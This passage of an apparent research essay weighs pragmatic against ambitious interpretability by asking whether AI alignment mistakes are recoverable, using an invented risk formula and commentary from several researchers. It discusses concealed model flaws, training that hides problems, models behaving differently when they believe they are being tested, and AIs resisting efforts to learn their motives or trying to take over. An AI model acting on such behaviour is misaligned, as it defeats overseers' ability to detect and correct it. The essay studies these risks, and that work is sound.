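Some of those cases involve no deception. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no ordinary laboratory test would have shown that the lead was making people more aggressive and less intelligent. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, which is in effect what happened. Wentworth also imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build at home. The design works and the plans spread, but nobody has thought to ask whether the generator could be turned into a bomb, a question the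 model would have answered truthfully.

Carlsmith replies in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people also learn from failures short of catastrophe. For example, they might study AIs caught trying to take over. Harm that builds up slowly also leaves people time to respond, as they eventually did with leaded petrol. This is a fair reply about flaws in general, but developers have to recover from the flaws their tools missed, and those may be the least likely to surface later.

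In a hypothetical set of 100 serious flaws spread across many models, 75 are open, meaning they show up in ordinary use while still harmless. The other 25 are concealed and show up only when it is too late. Audits catch 66 of the open flaws and 4 of the concealed ones. Of the 30 flaws they miss, 9 are open and 21 are concealed. Ordinary use would therefore reveal 75 per cent of all the flaws in time, but only 30 per cent of those the audits miss.

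The developers could not learn this from their own records. Until a concealed flaw did its damage, the records would list 79 flaws, 70 caught by audits and 9 that surfaced later, none of which had done lasting harm. Anyone judging from those records would conclude that mistakes are always recoverable.

Audits and ordinary use catch mostly the same flaws here because both depend on a flaw leaving traces in what a model writes or does. Tools that read activations might catch different flaws, which is a good reason to develop them. They would help less with a goal that training had made hard to detect in activations as well as in behaviour.

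### Explanations that nobody can check

Developers have found the causes of some simple flaws, such as the training data that made Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language. Lindsey describes a growing need to find the causes of real incidents too. This is harder when developers lack the background knowledge to judge an explanation.

Wentworth compares developers to a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches his enemy pour water through a heap of dung, then mix the result with charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord can't tell who is right, and hearing them argue won't help much unless he knows a great deal of chemistry. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives in his own yard on the instructions of an adviser he has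 no reason to trust. Developers could be in the same position when one AI explains another's behaviour. They could consult human experts instead, but people who know little about a subject are also bad at telling which experts are good.

However, people can often test an explanation without mastering the theory behind it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If the claim is true, removing that direction should make the model comply. Researchers found that it does, and they did not need to know how the rest of the model worked.

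This reply works for any behaviour that developers can safely reproduce, but not for claims about what an AI would do if it had the power to take over, because nobody can test those. It also isn't obvious that a complete account would help the lord, any more than a full drawing of an air conditioner would help Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader.

### Problems trained out of sight

Suppose a software company rewards its programmers when fewer error messages appear on a manager's dashboard. The programmers will fix some errors and stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard will show fewer errors, but customers will have as much trouble as before, and over time probably more.

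Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works in much the same way, fixing some problems and making the rest harder to see. Training favours whatever the raters tend to overlook, so this can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceitful. He considers it one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail. A company notices a problem, trains the model until the problem is no longer visible, and believes it has been fixed. One objection is that companies have always rewarded people for hiding problems. Wentworth replies that humanity has survived this only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

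A comment on Google DeepMind's announcement illustrates the difference between treating a symptom and removing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly when it thought it was being tested, so the commenter asked whether Anthropic had considered steering the released model to think so all the time. If this did not degrade the model's performance, it might eliminate the kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic had tested for. That could be a useful safeguard, but the model's good conduct would depend on its treating every situation as a test, and whatever made it behave worse outside tests would remain.

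Developers can sometimes fix a fault at its source. If mismatched training examples caused it, they can correct the examples and retrain the model without understanding everything else it learned. The assumption that mistakes are recoverable is therefore most plausible for flaws with a known origin, and least plausible when developers have only a score they want to lower.

### From one model to the next

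The commenter who wanted Google DeepMind to test its methods on model organisms trained to resist them worried that a lesson from one model may not apply to its successor. A member of the team replied that such a model could test one narrow prediction well, but doubted that discoveries from exploring it freely would apply elsewhere. The team member much preferred to study real models when they already show the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did with evaluation awareness. The commenter largely agreed about exploration, but still wanted people who develop methods to rely more on model organisms.

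*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) starts from a fairly hopeful scenario in which developers have a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on. The author is unsure whether developers could proceed carefully from there to an AI that accepts correction everywhere, and thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

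A defender of partial tools can answer that a lesson has to carry over only to the next model, which will usually resemble the last one. Nanda has argued that interpretability would be worth the investment even if it helped only with systems short of superintelligence. The argument from resemblance is convincing as long as each model differs little from the last in the ways that matter. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about a larger change, in which AIs begin working against people's attempts to learn about their motives. The methods that revealed those motives in earlier models could then stop working just when people most need them.

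### Time and willingness to act

A developer who finds a flaw still has to delay or withdraw the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had acted on this view by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

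Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. No incident had forced it to take these steps. This is good evidence that at least one leading company will make some sacrifices for caution.

The six-week pause is weaker evidence that developers would have enough time to correct a serious flaw. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead and needs five months to trace and remove a flaw, it has to give up its lead or release the model with the flaw. The pause also came before training began, so it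 does not show what a company would do with a finished model that had a flaw it could not fix.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. The complaint is reasonable, because careful work prevents many accidents but can't make up for not knowing which precautions would be sufficient.

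The best reply is that developers don't have to rely on their own willpower. Amodei proposes laws that would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. One person in the discussion of Google DeepMind's announcement thought people were too quick to rule out a pause, because large political changes often look impossible until they happen.

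Any of these measures would make mistakes easier to correct, but they would also give ambitious research more time. So people who defend partial tools by promising to slow down whenever something goes wrong weaken one of the main reasons for preferring them, which is that complete understanding would come too late.

### Putting numbers on the argument

A simple formula shows how these considerations interact. A release ends in irreversible loss if the model has a serious flaw, the tools miss it, and people then fail to recover. Let m be the chance of a serious flaw, d the chance that the tools detect one, and r the chance of recovering from one they miss. The chance of irreversible loss from a single release is m(1 − d)(1 − r). Over N releases it is

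risk = 1 − (1 − m(1 − d)(1 − r))^N.

The number of releases matters because, as Carlsmith notes, people who want a certain failure never to happen have to avoid it on every try.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten has a serious flaw and developers release 20 models. Partial tools detect 70 per cent of serious flaws, and complete understanding would detect 98 per cent. If nobody can recover from a missed flaw, partial tools leave a 3 per cent risk of an unrecoverable mistake per release (0.1 × 0.3), and a 46 per cent risk of at least one over 20 releases. Complete understanding would reduce the risk over 20 releases to 4 per cent.

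If people recover from 95 per cent of missed flaws, the totals fall to 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Partial tools look quite good in this situation, which is the one the five premises describe. But if only 30 per cent of missed flaws surface in time, as in the example of the 100 flaws, and people fix 95 per cent of those, the chance of recovery is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The totals are then 35 per cent and 3 per cent. Developers who are very good at fixing the problems they see are therefore in nearly as much danger as developers who can't recover from anything.

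These comparisons assume that complete understanding is available. Suppose instead that the field has to choose, and that ambitious work succeeds in time with probability q. If it fails, developers have no tool at all, so d is zero. The expected risk of choosing ambitious work is

q × (risk with complete understanding) + (1 − q) × (risk with no tool).

Ambitious work is the better choice if this is lower than the risk with partial tools, which happens when

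q > (no-tool risk − partial-tool risk) / (no-tool risk − complete-understanding risk).

When recovery is impossible, the right-hand side is (88 − 46) / (88 − 4), or about 0.50.

| Chance of recovering from a missed flaw | Risk with partial tools | Risk with complete understanding | Risk with no tool | Ambitious work is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 4% | 88% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.70 |
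| 0.285 | 35% | 3% | 77% | 0.57 |

Whether mistakes are recoverable does not settle the choice between partial tools and ambitious work, because the chance of reaching complete understanding in time can outweigh it in either direction. Someone who thinks that every serious failure is final, but gives complete understanding only a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, should still prefer partial tools on these numbers. Ambitious work is still the better choice for someone who thinks people can recover from almost everything but puts that chance at 80 per cent. A chance above one half is hard to justify today, because ARC more or less understands networks of only 32 weights, though a large supply of AI labour might change that.

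With a single release, the threshold doesn't depend on recoverability, because m and r cancel out and leave the ratio of the two detection rates, 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71. Over many releases, the threshold falls below that because risk accumulates. If developers with no tool are already 88 per cent likely to suffer a disaster, a failed gamble can't leave them much worse off than partial tools would.

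Recoverability has a much larger effect on how much is at stake. Replacing partial tools with complete understanding reduces risk by about 42 percentage points when no mistake is recoverable and by fewer than 3 when nearly all are. Someone who considers the two situations equally likely therefore has a threshold of about 0.52, much closer to the 0.50 for unrecoverable mistakes than to the 0.70 for recoverable ones.

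That result supports part of Wentworth's advice to concentrate on cases where trial and error fails. Those cases contain most of the danger, so they should count for more than their probability alone would justify. But working on them is worthwhile only if the work can improve how they turn out. Trial and error can also work for some of a model's flaws and fail for others, so people don't have to plan for only one outcome.

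### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats releases as independent and gives them all the same chances of a flaw, of detection and of recovery. But real models inherit data, methods and sometimes weights from earlier ones. If all 20 models had the same flaw or none did, and the tools caught it every time or never, the total risk with partial tools and no recovery would be 3 per cent instead of 46. Real releases probably fall between these two extremes.

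Detection also covers everything that has to happen before release, including finding the cause and removing it. If a fifth of apparent fixes only hide the symptom, the effective value of d for partial tools drops from 0.7 to 0.56. With no recovery, the total risk then rises from 46 to 59 per cent.

Amodei would object to assuming a fixed chance of serious flaws, since he thinks developers can change that chance through how they build and test their models. Interpretability might reduce it directly if, as Lindsey wants, it helps predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Developers could then prevent flaws instead of catching them. But the chance of serious flaws could also rise if developers trusted a tool so much that they trained more dangerous models.

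The least realistic assumption is that funding is all or nothing. Nobody proposes to abandon every partial tool, and failed ambitious research would probably leave something useful behind. If developers could still detect 60 per cent of flaws after the ambitious work failed, the threshold for q would fall from 0.50 to about 0.20 when no mistake is recoverable, and from 0.70 to about 0.26 when nearly all are. This changes the threshold more than raising the chance of recovery from zero to 95 per cent does.

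### The next researcher and the whole field

Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic work is about the marginal researcher, the next person to choose a project. Gao is more concerned with what the field should attempt. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he writes that "the point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs", though he concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

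Moving some researchers from ambitious to pragmatic work can reduce risk even if no mistake is recoverable. Suppose the field already does both kinds of work, partial tools detect 70 per cent of flaws, and there is a 10 per cent chance that complete understanding will arrive in time to replace them. The risk over 20 releases is then about 41 per cent. If ten researchers move to pragmatic work and raise the detection rate to 72 per cent, the total risk falls unless their departure cuts the chance of complete understanding by more than about half. Losing ten people is unlikely to cut it that much if hundreds remain on ambitious work, but it might if only 20 remain.

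The advice to the marginal researcher therefore depends on how many people already do each kind of work. Google DeepMind's team finds this hard to judge. In 2025 it had the impression that most people in the field preferred curiosity-driven science to pragmatic work, and that such science was over-represented because researchers enjoy it. It was less sure how many were trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Dan Hendrycks, commenting on the announcement, thought the ambitious approach had dominated for years because the community was too deferential to a few admired people, especially Olah.

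Anthropic's team has since shifted to concentrate on shorter-term work too. Each such change weakens the case for the next one, so Google DeepMind's advice will eventually stop being good if enough researchers follow it.

Some people who replied to Gao were happy with a division of labour. One was glad that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and thought the whole field would benefit as long as both published their results. A supporter of ambitious work praised pragmatic interpretability but did not want everyone to move to it, and guessed that people who did want this mainly doubted that ambitious research had any promising lines of work. If that guess is right, the two sides disagree more about feasibility than about whether people can recover from mistakes.

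### Ngo and Shah on incremental work

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who brought up Newton and Darwin in reply to Google DeepMind, devoted most of his comment to AI safety more widely. He thought large parts of the field had stopped even trying to solve misalignment. MIRI, Christiano and a few others had once aimed for a fundamental understanding of intelligence. Ngo wrote that many of that generation seemed to have given up on this goal but at least knew what it was. He feared that younger researchers would abandon it before they knew it existed.

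Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people really think smaller steps can reduce the risk substantially. His examples included monitoring models' written reasoning, interpreting reasoning models, and AI control (safeguards designed to work even if a model is misaligned). Shah thought any of these could prevent a catastrophe, but he conceded that people might not know in advance that they had solved the problem.

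Ngo then distinguished three kinds of work. The first, which includes alarming demonstrations of what AI can do, is useful mainly for influencing politics. The second is engineering, which is meant to make models more aligned but may not explain anything fundamental. The third is science, which might reveal something basic about intelligence, and if it works, people will know that beforehand.

Ngo considered ambitious interpretability science, and saw pragmatic interpretability as an attempt at engineering that might turn into politics. For example, research on stopping models from acting differently in tests could become part of a method for repairing them, or it could end up mostly providing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He still thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than most of the work he was criticising.

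Shah answered that engineering in this broad sense includes much of what most people call science and accounts for the vast majority of progress in the world. He concluded that people who think it can succeed for AI should lean towards it. Ngo objected that engineering can easily do harm and succeeds only if people get lucky. He put the chance of doom below 50 per cent, and was not claiming that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, were about the only parts of AI safety he felt confident were good.

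Shah replied that almost any action might backfire. He would give any part of the field, including the scientific part, at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse. He cared about the expected effect, and he thought engineering as a whole reduced risk substantially.

Shah also found Ngo's views hard to combine. He thinks that in complicated situations the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as conditions improve. On a standard S-shaped curve, one step of improvement might raise the chance from 50 to 73 per cent in the middle, but only from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent near the bottom. Someone who thinks success and failure are both fairly likely is near the middle, where many modest improvements should help.

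Shah acknowledged some exceptions. Small steps would achieve little if, for example, there were a 70 per cent chance that things would almost certainly go well and a 30 per cent chance that they would almost certainly go badly. They might also fail to help if people couldn't tell which changes were improvements. He thought few people held such views, but the second exception deserves more weight than he gave it, because a tool that makes problems less visible looks like an improvement until it fails.

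Neither Ngo nor Shah discussed recoverable mistakes directly, but the idea helps to explain why they disagreed. Ngo wants research that lets people know in advance whether a method works. Such research is much more valuable if a failure would be final than if people can safely find out afterwards. Shah's argument about average effects requires only that engineering improves the odds more than the alternatives would, whether or not mistakes are recoverable. This is close to what the formula showed.

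Another participant questioned whether curiosity was such a good guide, since the desire to uncover deep truths had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo replied that the rise of deep learning had actually paused the study of cognition, because researchers began to pursue measurable performance instead. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. The worry also applies to ambitious interpretability, because a full understanding of how networks work might help people build more powerful ones. Neither the five premises nor the formula includes that risk.

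### Starting slow research early

Mistakes are likely to get harder to recover from as AIs become more capable. Suppose people can recover from 95 per cent of missed flaws in the first 15 of 20 releases, but from none in the last five. With partial tools throughout, the total risk is 16 per cent, nearly all of it from those five releases. If developers use partial tools at first and have complete understanding by the sixteenth release, the total risk falls to 3 per cent.

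In this case, being able to recover from early mistakes is a reason to do both kinds of work. Partial tools are good enough for now, and ambitious research could finish while they remain so. Even if that research had only a 20 per cent chance of being ready by the sixteenth release, the expected risk would fall from 16 to about 13 per cent. The calculation ignores whatever the research takes away from work on partial tools, so the real benefit would be smaller.

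Researchers can often wait to build a partial tool until the problem it addresses appears, since a new probe or steering vector may take only weeks to make. Ambitious research may require a series of steps, each depending on the one before. Gao expects that an interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2. Hiring more people in the final year would not replace the earlier steps. If researchers wait until complete understanding is clearly necessary, they may start too late.

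Google DeepMind's team usually limits open-ended exploration to two weeks, but accepts that the limit should be longer for research that takes longer to show results, such as developing new kinds of network. The limit is a point for review, and researchers can continue if they are still making progress or have more ideas. A slow project could therefore continue, provided that its reviewers count a better explanation as progress.

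Early work can also be wasted. The models that researchers study now may be very different from the ones that matter, and AI could later do the same work much faster. If ten years of human research would take AI agents six months, starting now might bring the result forward by only a few months. But the agents would need to know what counts as a correct explanation, and every method scores zero on today's strictest tests. Better tests are therefore among the most useful things to start on early, because people will need them whether humans or AIs do the explaining.
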